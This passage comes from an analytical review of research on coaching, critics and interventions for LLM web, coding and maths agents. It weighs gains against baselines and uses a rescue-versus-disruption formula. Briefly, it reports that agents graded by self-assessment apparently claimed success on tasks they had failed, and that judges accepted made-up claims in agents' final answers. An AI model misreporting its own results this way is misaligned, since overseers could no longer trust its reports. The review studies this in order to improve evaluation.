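The rest of the evidence is weaker. The 38B agent started 2.2 points below the 32B agent and gained 6.5 points more, so a higher baseline didn't always mean a larger gain. Neither gap is much larger than chance would produce, though, so this isn't a strong counterexample. Three agents also can't show where a threshold lies. It could be anywhere between baselines of 33% and 47%, or between 7 and 32 billion parameters, or the benefit could rise gradually with no threshold. The 38B agent also comes from a different developer than the two Qwen models, and might be better at following instructions. A proper test would use several sizes from one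 model family, with the same coach and the same memory.

### Does baseline success predict the gain?

The paper's site-by-site results allow a rough test of the hypothesis within each agent, because an agent that almost always fails on one website may succeed half the time on another. If the benefit of coaching depends on how close the agent already is to succeeding, coaching should help most on sites where the agent has a middling success rate.

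These results are available only for the frozen memory. The next table groups the websites by the agent's success rate without a coach, and shows how many percentage points that rate changed with Qwen3-8B as coach. It uses the higher baseline for the 7B agent.

| Agent | Sites below 30% alone | Sites at 30–65% alone | Sites above 65% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.0 | −6.0 | −17.1 (one site) |
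| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0 | +9.5 | +5.6 |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | +4.0 | +15.3 | +4.7 |

For the two larger agents, the gains peak in the middle group, as the hypothesis predicts. This supports the hypothesis better than the overall totals do, but the evidence is still fairly thin because the top group has only three sites for each of these agents. With GPT-4o as coach, the 38B agent shows a similar peak, but the 32B agent's gains are almost flat, at 3.9, 5.7 and 4.8 points.

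Another problem is that the lowest group consists entirely of Booking.com, Google Flights and Google Search for the 32B agent, and mostly of these sites for the 38B agent. GPT-4o completed only 19 of the 129 tasks on them. If the sites were blocking automated visitors, no advice would have helped even a competent agent, and the memory would have held few successful runs for the coach to draw on.

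The 7B agent's results are the bigger problem for the hypothesis. On the seven sites where it succeeded 30–65% of the time alone, coaching lowered its success rate by 6 points, while the larger agents gained 9.5 and 15.3 points on their own middle sites. These differences are about three and four standard errors. Evidently, an agent can succeed about half the time alone and still not benefit from the advice. So a threshold, if there is one, probably depends less on how often the agent succeeds than on whether it can apply a hint from another agent's run to its own situation. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, but not the simpler rule that coaching helps when the agent's success rate alone is in the right range.

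### Memory or coaching?

WebCoach supplies records of past runs and a model that interprets them, but no experiment had the agent read the five summaries itself or the coach work without them. The 38B agent's gain might therefore come from the records alone. The experiments also had no compute-matched baseline.

The source of the records also matters. In the frozen setting they came from GPT-4o, a stronger agent than any of the three, so any improvement there comes at least partly from a strong model's old runs, which Qwen3-8B used to coach weaker agents. The setting with the agent's own runs is a cleaner test of a weak coach, because the memory contained nothing from GPT-4o's runs. All three agents did better in this setting than with the same coach using GPT-4o's runs, and Liu and colleagues argue that agents learn best from their own experience. But the advantage was 0.6 to 4.0 points,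 at most 1.5 standard errors.

The threshold could also arise because weak agents have worse records in their own memory, rather than because they reason badly. About two-thirds of the 7B agent's runs failed, so its coach could offer many warnings but few routes that worked. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B agent also failed to gain from GPT-4o's records, which were the same for all three agents.

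### Were the successes real?

The scores depend on how Liu and colleagues judged success. They used the evaluation built into Browser Use, the framework that ran their agents. This evaluation compares the state after the agent's last action with the user's request. The *Output Format* page of Browser Use's documentation warns that the framework's success flag "reports the agent's own assessment" and advises users to check important results independently. The agent's final output in the HomePod example contains such a flag.

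Letting agents judge their own success could distort the comparison between weak and strong ones. On the three sites that GPT-4o found hardest, the 7B agent working alone scored 26%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, 13% for the 38B agent and 8% for the 32B agent. The weakest agent is unlikely to have been the best on the hardest sites. It probably often reported success when it had failed. If so, its true baseline was lower than the table suggests, and some of its losses under coaching may be false successes that disappeared. With GPT-4o's runs and Qwen3-8B as coach, these three sites accounted for 11 tasks of its 34-task loss. Coaching could also raise a score without improving the work, by making an agent more confident in a wrong answer.

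*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also found this kind of error in web agents. People checked the runs of six agents, and WebVoyager's automatic judge, which relies on screenshots and the agent's final answer, agreed with them on only 71–82% of runs, depending on the agent and the judging model. They disagreed mainly because the judge accepted made-up claims in the agents' final answers. A different judge, which used only the last screenshot, did not detect when an agent had skipped an earlier step.

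The benchmark has problems of its own. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024. Once the date has passed, no agent can do the task unless someone updates the date. This may be one reason every agent did so badly on Booking.com and Google Flights. Results also vary with the country the agent connects from and whether a site shows it a CAPTCHA that day.

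At the other extreme, many tasks are too easy to test much browsing skill. About 15% have answers that a language model probably knows already or could find with one search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks, a higher rate than any of the three WebCoach agents achieved without coaching. Because those agents started from such a low rate, a coach might produce a large gain just by getting them to search sooner and wander less. That gain would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that coaching helps an agent that already has those habits.

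Most of these faults affect coached and uncoached runs alike, so they don't easily explain a gain as large as 14 points. But they make it harder to treat 33%, 47% or 50% as measures of how close an agent is to being able to do the work. OpenAI reported that its Operator agent completed 87% of the original benchmark, but when Akkil and colleagues tested it on a stricter version, with two people reviewing each task, it completed 68.6%. Some of that difference comes from harder tasks, but it shows that a baseline can shift by nearly 20 points with the choice of tasks and judge. That is larger than the gap in baselines between the agent that gained nothing from coaching and the agents that improved.

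### The upper edge

The hypothesis also predicts that coaching loses its value for agents that are already very good, but WebCoach doesn't test this. The strongest agent that received coaching completed 49.5% of the tasks without a coach. GPT-4o completed 65.3%, but it was tested as an agent only for comparison and never with a coach. Stronger systems existed. Akkil and colleagues list several with reported scores above 80% on WebVoyager, though the developers left out different tasks and judged success in different ways.

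Liu and colleagues concluded that larger agents benefit more from guidance, which points away from an upper edge. Their results are equally compatible with gains that keep growing as agents improve and gains that peak at a success rate of around 50% and then shrink. The smaller gains on sites where the larger agents already succeeded more than 65% of the time hint at a decline. But an agent that fails on only 30% of tasks has less room to improve, so a smaller gain there doesn't necessarily mean that the advice has become less useful.

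## When does stepping in rescue more runs than it ruins?

The more often an agent succeeds alone, the fewer failing runs a coach can rescue and the more successful runs it can ruin. By this reasoning alone, the weakest agents should gain most from coaching, but WebCoach's 7B agent gained nothing.

### The arithmetic

Applying the rule requires results for the same tasks with and without help. In one experiment, the agent Qwen-3-8B worked on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. A small critic interrupted the agent whenever the critic predicted failure.

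| | Succeeded with critic | Failed with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Failed alone | 7 | 35 | 42 |

The number of correct answers fell only from 58 to 54, but 18 results changed. Seven failures became successes and 11 successes became failures.

Let *p* be the agent's baseline failure rate, *r* the recovery rate (the share of its failures that help turns into successes) and *d* the disruption rate (the share of its successes that help turns into failures). Here *p* is 42/100 = 0.42, *r* is 7/42 = 0.17 and *d* is 11/58 = 0.19. Rescued runs make up a share *p*·*r* of all tasks and ruined runs a share (1 − *p*)·*d*, so:

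change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

In the example this is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04. Help pays when the change is positive, which means *p*·*r* > (1 − *p*)·*d*. Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, or:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. It is 53% in the example, but the agent failed only 42% of the time, so the critic made things worse.

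A pilot by the same researchers on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks, gave the opposite result. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of the failures (*r* = 0.12) but ruined 56% of the successes (*d* = 0.56). The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, and the predicted change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points (4.7 before rounding). The predicted change is positive because there were so few successes to ruin.

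Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting and shows that the required ratio of *r* to *d* rises steeply with the agent's success rate. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, *r* has to be more than three times *d*. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times *d*. Since *r* can't exceed 1, help can't raise the 95% agent's success rate if it ruins more than one in 19 of the runs that would have succeeded.

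This is a serious obstacle for a weak coach with a strong agent. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading the other model's worked solution. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% alone and Mistral 34.6%. Mistral's solutions rescued 40% of Llama's failures and ruined 27% of its successes. But Llama had only 81 failures and 419 successes, so it gained 32 problems and lost 114, and its score fell to 67.4%. In the other direction, Llama's solutions rescued 263 of Mistral's 327 failures and ruined 10 of its 173 successes, raising its score to 85.2%. Complete solutions are easier to copy than advice, so a hint from Mistral might have ruined fewer of Llama's successes but also rescued fewer of its failures.

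### A critic that only raises an alarm

The HotPotQA and ALFWorld figures come from a larger experiment with three agents, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The critic had only 0.6 billion parameters, but it was good at predicting which runs would fail, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It does not measure how the agent reacts to an alarm.

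When the predicted risk passed a set level, usually 60%, the system either undid the agent's step or warned the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw risk scores and with scores calibrated to match actual failure rates more closely. They ran each task three times, using 100 questions from HotPotQA, 202 tasks from ALFWorld, and 30 from GAIA, whose questions call for web searches and other tools. The table shows success rates in percent, with the range across the versions of the critic. The ALFWorld results cover only two agents.

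| Agent | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic | GAIA alone | GAIA with critic | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 15.0–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.0 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | – | – |

MiniMax's performance clearly collapsed, falling by at least 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The other losses are less certain, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more on HotPotQA and 12 or more on GAIA. All of GLM's losses and some of Qwen's are smaller than these thresholds.

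The best result on ALFWorld, Qwen's gain of 2.8 points, is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.014, so chance would produce a gain this large about 1.4% of the time. But this was the best of four versions, and the researchers' own correction for multiple comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of versions. That would give 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The researchers concluded that intervention hurts when agents usually succeed and can help when they usually fail. GAIA doesn't fit this well, because Qwen failed 81% of those tasks alone and intervention still lowered its success rate in every version. A high failure rate isn't enough for intervention to help if the agent can't use the interruption to succeed.

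The published counts of recoveries and disruptions, which combine HotPotQA and GAIA, also have a problem. They show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, 66 and 31 for Qwen, and 61 and 62 for MiniMax. If these counts were right, GLM and Qwen would have improved and MiniMax would have stayed level. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the *r* and *d* values the researchers calculated from these counts.

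### How an accurate alarm does harm

Most of the damage happened in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. For example, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf as the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic flagged the answer, so Qwen started searching, which triggered more flags, and it used up its 18 steps without answering. MiniMax was especially prone to this. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

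Interruptions sometimes helped. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter. After three interruptions, it looked up the answer and correctly chose Seals.

Even when a critic correctly spots an error, interrupting can be unnecessary, because agents fix many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form, then corrected the mistake by returning to the form.

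Better timing of the alarms didn't solve the problem for Qwen on HotPotQA. It scored 51% when the critic chose when to undo a step, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. The best alarm level brought it to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved alone. A larger critic didn't help either. Four versions with 14 billion parameters had AUROCs ranging from 0.75 to 0.93, none better than the small critic's.

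Interruptions also affected the agents differently. Before calibration, the critic averaged 2.5 interruptions per task with GLM and 2.8 with MiniMax. Undoing steps at those rates left GLM's HotPotQA score unchanged but lowered MiniMax's by 26 points.

These results are better evidence about interruption than about coaching, because the critic never explained what was wrong or what to do instead. In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the task. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But each agent's own model wrote these explanations, so the agents still got no explanation from another model.

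Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested LivePlan, a system that uses fixed rules to detect trouble, such as repeated actions or a patch submitted without testing. When a rule raises an alarm, an adviser model recommends a next step. On SWE-bench Pro, a hard set of software tasks, this raised the success rates of three agents by 5.5, 12.3 and 15.2 points. The same alarms with prewritten messages raised them by only 1.7, 3.2 and 5.8 points, so most of the benefit depended on what the adviser wrote. The team also reports few losses among runs that had already been succeeding.

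LivePlan's advisers were all stronger than the agents they advised. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues argue that an equally capable adviser "offers no guidance beyond what the executor could already reach", but they didn't test this.

### How much could a perfect critic gain?

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. It would ruin no successes, so the gain would be *p*·*r*. In the alarm experiment, the estimated ceiling on HotPotQA was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax.

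Their paper gives the ceiling as 4 to 8 points in one place and as 1 to 3 in its conclusion. The estimates support 4 to 8. The lower range looks closer to the real critic's gains on ALFWorld, which were 0.3 to 2.8 points. The ceiling can also be higher than 8 points, since the rates from the ALFWorld pilot imply 0.89 × 0.12, or about 11 points.

Better prediction alone can't achieve much on HotPotQA because the ceiling there is low. The intervention also has to rescue more of the runs it interrupts. By the same estimates, it would rescue 18% of Qwen's failures, 16% of GLM's and 11% of MiniMax's. Running the task again would do better, since the researchers' figures for picking the better of two finished attempts imply that a second attempt succeeds on 26%, 23% and 31% of those failures, respectively.

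### What a pilot can detect

Because *r* and *d* vary so much, the researchers recommend measuring them before using a critic. The user runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, then turns it on only if the failure rate is clearly above *d*/(*r* + *d*). On ALFWorld, this pilot correctly predicted that the critic would help.

A 50-task pilot is good at detecting large losses, but not small gains. A 26-point drop means losing 13 tasks out of 50, which is hard to miss. If the results of *n* tasks change, the difference between rescues and losses has a standard error of about √*n*. At the ALFWorld rates, about 8 of 50 tasks would change, so the standard error would be about 3 tasks, or 6 percentage points, which is more than the predicted gain of 4.5 points. Running every task three times would reduce the standard error to about 3.3 points at best.

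Some results would change even if the helper did nothing. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two versions of a customer-service agent that differed only in a system for sharing warnings, which was empty and therefore inactive. Of 100 tasks, one version alone completed 21 and the other alone completed 11, an apparent gain of 10 points. In a repeat, each version alone completed 13.

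Asking a model to reconsider changes some of its answers even without advice. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on one benchmark and 39% on another after reflecting alone. When it could also read other models' answers and reasoning, it changed about 51%.

A good pilot needs a comparison in which the agent revises its work without advice. Reitich made this comparison with 357 working programs. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of them when it revised them on its own and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. Blaming Mistral's help for all 100 would overstate the harm it did.

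Pilot results also depend on the mix of tasks. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, average rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a similar sample to within about 0.8 points. But when the new problems were all of one difficulty level, the predictions were off by about 7 points on average. So a pilot on easy bug fixes may be a poor predictor of results on hard ones.

### The same rule from the success side

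*PACE* contains the same rule, stated for debates between models. Let *s* be the success rate, so that *s* = 1 − *p*. Proposition 3.2 assumes that in each round of discussion, a wrong answer becomes right with a fixed probability and a right answer becomes wrong with another. With *r* and *d* for these probabilities, the change in one round is:

(1 − *s*)·*r* − *s*·*d*

This is the earlier formula with *p* replaced by 1 − *s*. The success rate falls whenever *s* is above *s*\* = *r*/(*r* + *d*), or equivalently when *p* is below *d*/(*r* + *d*).

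The proposition also covers repeated rounds. If *r* + *d* is no more than 1, each round multiplies the distance from *s*\* by 1 − *r* − *d*, so the success rate moves steadily towards *s*\* without passing it. With the ALFWorld rates, *s*\* is 0.12/0.68, or about 18%. An agent that starts at 11% rises to 15.5% after one round and 17% after two. An agent that starts at 50% falls to 28% after one round.

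One way to avoid a net loss is to check each change before accepting it. In Reitich's test, Mistral's solutions rescued 32 of Llama's answers and ruined 114. A checker that kept all 32 improvements and blocked more than 72% of the damaging changes would have produced a net gain. *PACE* generalises this result. As the checker lets through fewer harmful changes, *s*\* approaches 100%, so even a very good agent can benefit.

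*PACE* also warns against using the rule as evidence when you calculate the break-even rate and the baseline from the same runs. By the rule, help is then worthwhile exactly when the success rate went up, so the rule is guaranteed to match the result. It makes a prediction only when you apply it to new runs.

### Why the weakest agent may still gain nothing

If *r* and *d* are the same for every agent, an agent that fails more often has more runs to rescue and fewer to ruin, so the agent that always fails gains most. This contradicts the edge-of-competence hypothesis.

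The two fit together if recovery depends on competence. An agent that doesn't understand the task may not be able to use good advice, which would put its *r* close to zero. If *r* were constant, the gain could not peak in the middle, whatever happened to *d*, because the gain can't exceed (1 − *s*)·*r*, which is largest when *s* is zero. So *r* has to rise with competence, fast enough to outweigh the shrinking number of failures.

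The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns *d* is 0.1, but *r* is fixed at 0.2 in one and is half the agent's success rate (0.5*s*) in the other.

| Success rate alone | Change with *r* = 0.2 | Change with *r* = 0.5*s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 points | 0 |
| 20% | +14 | +6 |
| 40% | +8 | +8 |
| 60% | +2 | +6 |
| 80% | −4 | 0 |
| 90% | −7 | −4.5 |

If recovery rises with the agent's success rate *s*, the change is (1 − *s*)·0.5*s* − 0.1*s*, or 0.4*s* − 0.5*s*². It peaks at 8 points when the agent succeeds 40% of the time and is negative above 80%. Different numbers would move the peak away from 40%.

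Gains can also peak at middling success rates when coach and agent are equally good. In one of the mathematical models of debate in *PACE*, an agent corrects a wrong answer with a probability proportional to the share of its peers that are right, and abandons a right answer with a probability proportional to the share that are wrong. If the peers are as good as the agent, its success rate *s* changes by (*a* − *b*)·*s*(1 − *s*), where *a* and *b* measure how readily it follows good and bad examples. If *a* is larger, the gain is greatest at a success rate of 50%. It is small for weak agents, because their peers are usually wrong too, and for strong agents, because few of their answers need correcting.

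Some experiments suggest that very weak agents can't use help. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model improved the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model but not those of a 1-billion-parameter model. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the puzzles even with feedback and repeated attempts, while GPT-5-Thinking improved the most and reached 68%.

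Larger gains don't always mean higher recovery. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a smaller and a larger model repaired flawed answers with and without feedback. The smaller model gained more points but started with far more failures. *RefineBench* (2025) gave two models the criteria for a good answer and let them revise. The next table compares these results with LivePlan's. The last column divides the gain by the baseline failure rate. The gain is net of any ruined runs, so this ratio is a lower bound on *r*.

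| Help | Agent | Alone (%) | With help (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for a good answer | Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 46% |
| Criteria for a good answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 75.8 | 46.3 | 66% |
| User feedback | Smaller model | 26 | 53 | 27 | 36% |
| User feedback | Larger model | 70 | 89 | 19 | 63% |
| LivePlan, SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 28.4 | 15.2 | 18% |
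| LivePlan, SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 12.3 | 16% |
| LivePlan, SWE-bench Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 5.5 | 11% |
| LivePlan, SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 48.4 | 10.6 | 17% |
| LivePlan, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 18% |
| LivePlan, SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2 | 79.2 | 5.0 | 19% |

With criteria or user feedback, the stronger agent recovered from a larger share of its failures. With LivePlan, that share hardly depended on the agent's baseline, and the gains shrank mainly because agents with higher baselines had fewer failures to recover from. MiniMax had a different adviser from the other two agents, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

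None of these results shows a clear peak in the middle. Llama-3.1-70B fits the hypothesis worst, since it started at 4.7% and gained 43.5 points once it knew the criteria. It could evidently write much better answers but hadn't known what the task required. A low success rate may therefore reflect a lack of information or a lack of ability, and a coach can usually supply only the information.

Recovery may also fall again among strong agents. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three models to correct their own mistakes on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and corrected 5 of its 30 mistakes (17%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku solved 66% and 70%, and corrected 27% and 29% of theirs. With up to three rounds of checking, DeepSeek reached 20%, while the other two exceeded 60%. Li argues that a strong model's remaining mistakes are deeper. By the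 models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation slips, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

These were older models working without a coach, and 30 mistakes is a small sample. But the result needn't conflict with the evidence from weaker agents. All three of Li's models solved about two-thirds of the problems or more, while the agents in *RefineBench* started at 5% and 30%. Recovery could rise as an agent becomes able to use help, then fall once only its hardest mistakes remain.

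## Does the coach's size matter, or the agent's?

An agent's size may matter more than its coach's if the agent needs a certain competence to use advice. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, concludes that the agent's size does matter more. Its evidence that the coach's size makes little difference is stronger than its evidence about the agent's size. But the coach's size makes little difference mainly when the coach comments on the agent's own work, because a coach that supplies part of the solution has to be good at the task.

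### Learning from a second attempt

In Learning to Coach, the agent first tries a maths problem or a simple game alone. The coach reads the attempt and writes notes on what went wrong, which intermediate results to keep and what to try next. The agent then tries again with the notes, and a program checks the result.

During training, the coach writes eight versions of the notes for each first attempt, and the agent makes a new attempt with each version. A successful attempt earns its notes a reward *R* of 1, and a failed one earns 0. The training signal for version *i* compares its reward with the other seven:

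*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If three of the eight versions lead to success, those three each get a signal of about +1.3 and the other five each get about −0.8. The coach then becomes more likely to write notes like the three that succeeded. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the coach learns nothing from that problem.

The process can continue for more rounds, and the coach replaces its notes after each attempt. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each coach started as a copy of its agent. The maths test had 1,000 problems, which each agent attempted 16 times.

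### Changing only the coach

In one experiment the agent was always the 4B model, and the coach had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The three trained coaches brought the agent to about the same accuracy, both on its second attempt and on its tenth. With untrained coaches, the agent's accuracy was lower, but again similar across the three sizes. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact figures.

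The 8B model solves 75.8% of these problems alone and the 1.7B model solves 61.4%, so a large difference in ability had little effect on the coaching. This suggests that the coaches weren't mainly solving the problems and passing on the answers, because the 8B coach would then have had a clear advantage.

That was a risk because the coach's instructions allow it to write down candidate answers. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a coach on maths, it increasingly wrote out full solutions after a few hundred training steps. The reward encourages this, since a coach earns the maximum if it gives a correct solution and the agent always copies it, whereas an agent given only general advice can still fail. Chen and colleagues trained the coaches in this comparison for only 100 steps.

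The coach was smaller than the agent in only one pairing, a 1.7B coach with a 4B agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small coach could improve a "much larger" agent, but this experiment doesn't test that.

*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested all four pairings of a 1.7B or 4B coach with a 1.7B or 4B agent. The coach is a planner that outlines four different approaches before the agent starts. The table shows the percentage of 90 competition maths problems solved with trained planners, first in a single attempt, then in at least one of 64 attempts.

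| Agent | One attempt: alone | With 1.7B planner | With 4B planner | 64 attempts: alone | With 1.7B planner | With 4B planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 25.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| 4B | 37.2 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The small planner did as well as the larger one, even though it had trained with the smaller agent. Changing the agent's size affected single-attempt results much more than changing the planner's size. But most of that difference existed without a planner, and the larger agent didn't consistently gain more from having one. The 1.7B planner helped the larger agent more than the smaller one on single attempts (4.9 points against 2.1) but less over 64 attempts (4.4 against 8.9).

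### Does a larger agent gain more?

Chen and colleagues call the agent's capacity "the dominant factor" and say that pairing the same coach with a stronger agent improves results far more than using a larger coach does. They base this on the percentages of maths problems solved, shown in the table below. The last column is the gain from the first attempt to the tenth with a trained coach.

| Agent and coach | First attempt, alone | Second attempt, untrained coach | Second attempt, trained coach | Tenth attempt, untrained coach | Tenth attempt, trained coach | Gain (points) |
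|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 61.4 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 9.6 |
| 4B | 67.7 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 82.6 | 14.9 |
| 8B | 75.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 9.8 |

Larger agents reach higher final accuracy, but they are also more accurate without help. The 8B agent improved about as much as the 1.7B agent. Larger agents were also always paired with larger coaches, so the table never shows the same coach with two different agents.

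The 4B pair's larger gain resembles the peak that the edge-of-competence hypothesis predicts, but it appears only when the coaches are trained. With untrained coaches, the gains by the tenth attempt were 8.5, 7.8 and 7.1 points. Training the coach added 7.1 points for the 4B pair, compared with 1.1 for the 1.7B pair and 2.7 for the 8B pair. Only one result is reported per size, so training may simply have gone better for the 4B coach.

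A better test keeps the coach fixed and changes the agent. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a step-by-step plan for a program and another write the code. The next table shows how nine of their agents performed with plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. LiveCodeBench v6 has 175 programming problems, and Code2Bench has 217 smaller tasks. Gains are in percentage points.

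| Agent | LiveCodeBench alone (%) | With plan (%) | Gain | Gain on Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.4 | 40.2 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 50.1 | 25.5 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 52.0 | 21.7 | 7.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 68.0 | 21.1 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 72.2 | 18.5 | 3.8 |
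| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3 | 71.1 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 73.0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

On LiveCodeBench, the gains are largest for mid-strength agents and smaller for the weakest and strongest. They shrink for the strongest because GPT-5.6-Sol solves only 66.9% of the problems with its own plans, so it can add little to an agent that already solves 65%.

Results for the weakest agents are harder to interpret. Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3-4B had almost the same score alone, but Qwen's gain was one and a half times as large, so baseline success doesn't measure how well an agent can follow a plan. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest model in each family gained least, which suggests that size affects this ability. On Code2Bench, however, the weakest agents gained about as much as the mid-range ones, so that benchmark shows no sign of a lower threshold.

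These results come from a very capable planner, so we can't infer from them what a weak coach would achieve. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of help. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents' memories, found that the same records of past work helped moderately capable agents and hurt the strongest ones.

### Smaller agents are easier to mislead

The difference between smaller and larger agents was clearer when the notes were irrelevant. Chen and colleagues took notes from 64 maths problems and gave them to agents working on 250 others. With untrained coaches, the 1.7B agent's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 49.9% and the 4B agent's fell from 71.0% to 62.5%, while the 8B agent's rose from 77.2% to 78.0%. Training the coaches to write notes that help with other problems recovered at most 1.4 points.

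The 1.7B agent lost 14.5 points, so it must have failed at least 23% of the problems it would otherwise have solved. The prompt probably made this worse by telling the agent to explain which notes it used and how, which encourages an agent to use notes it should ignore. The coach was also the same size as the agent, so the 8B coach's notes may have been less misleading. Still, if larger agents are better at ignoring bad advice, this partly offsets their main disadvantage of having more successes to lose.

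### A very weak agent that gained a lot

An agent can start with a very low success rate and still gain a lot from coaching. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the 1.7B agent won 7.4% of games alone, 65.4% after one round with a trained coach, and 73.0% on its tenth attempt. In Sokoban, a puzzle of pushing a box onto a target, one round of coaching raised a 4B agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.6%.

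But the games were hard partly because the instructions left out some of the rules. The second attempt also used the same map as the first, so the coach could record where everything was. One published FrozenLake note lists the positions of both holes on the three-by-three grid and the four moves that reach the goal. An agent needs very little ability to follow the note. A low score can reflect missing information, as in *RefineBench*, where criteria for a good answer helped a weak model a lot.

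An untrained coach's notes did not always help more than rereading the first attempt. The FrozenLake agent won 36.5% of the time when it reread its own first game, but only 23.4% with an untrained coach's notes. On maths, rereading lowered the 1.7B agent's accuracy from 61.4% to 54.3%, while an untrained coach raised it to 66.1%. A transcript of a game contains facts about the map, but a failed maths solution may mostly contain mistakes for the agent to repeat.

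Chen and colleagues also trained a coach to write notes that would help on other maps, and the agent's success on unseen maps rose well above its baseline. This is better evidence that a coach can give general advice, though the advice could still be crude. One published note gives down, right, right and down as a route that avoids the obstacles, but on the map in the earlier example that route leads into a hole.

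### Coaching or more thinking?

The coached agent also gets more computation because it makes a second attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore gave unaided agents about 32,000 tokens per maths problem, twice the usual limit.

| Agent | Usual limit, alone | Doubled limit, alone | One round of coaching | Ten attempts with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 61.4 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| 4B | 67.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 82.6 |

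For the 1.7B agent, longer thinking alone did as well as one round of coaching. For the 4B agent, longer thinking gained 9.3 points and coaching gained 11. The coached system also had a slightly larger token budget, since two attempts and a set of notes can use up to about 41,000 tokens.

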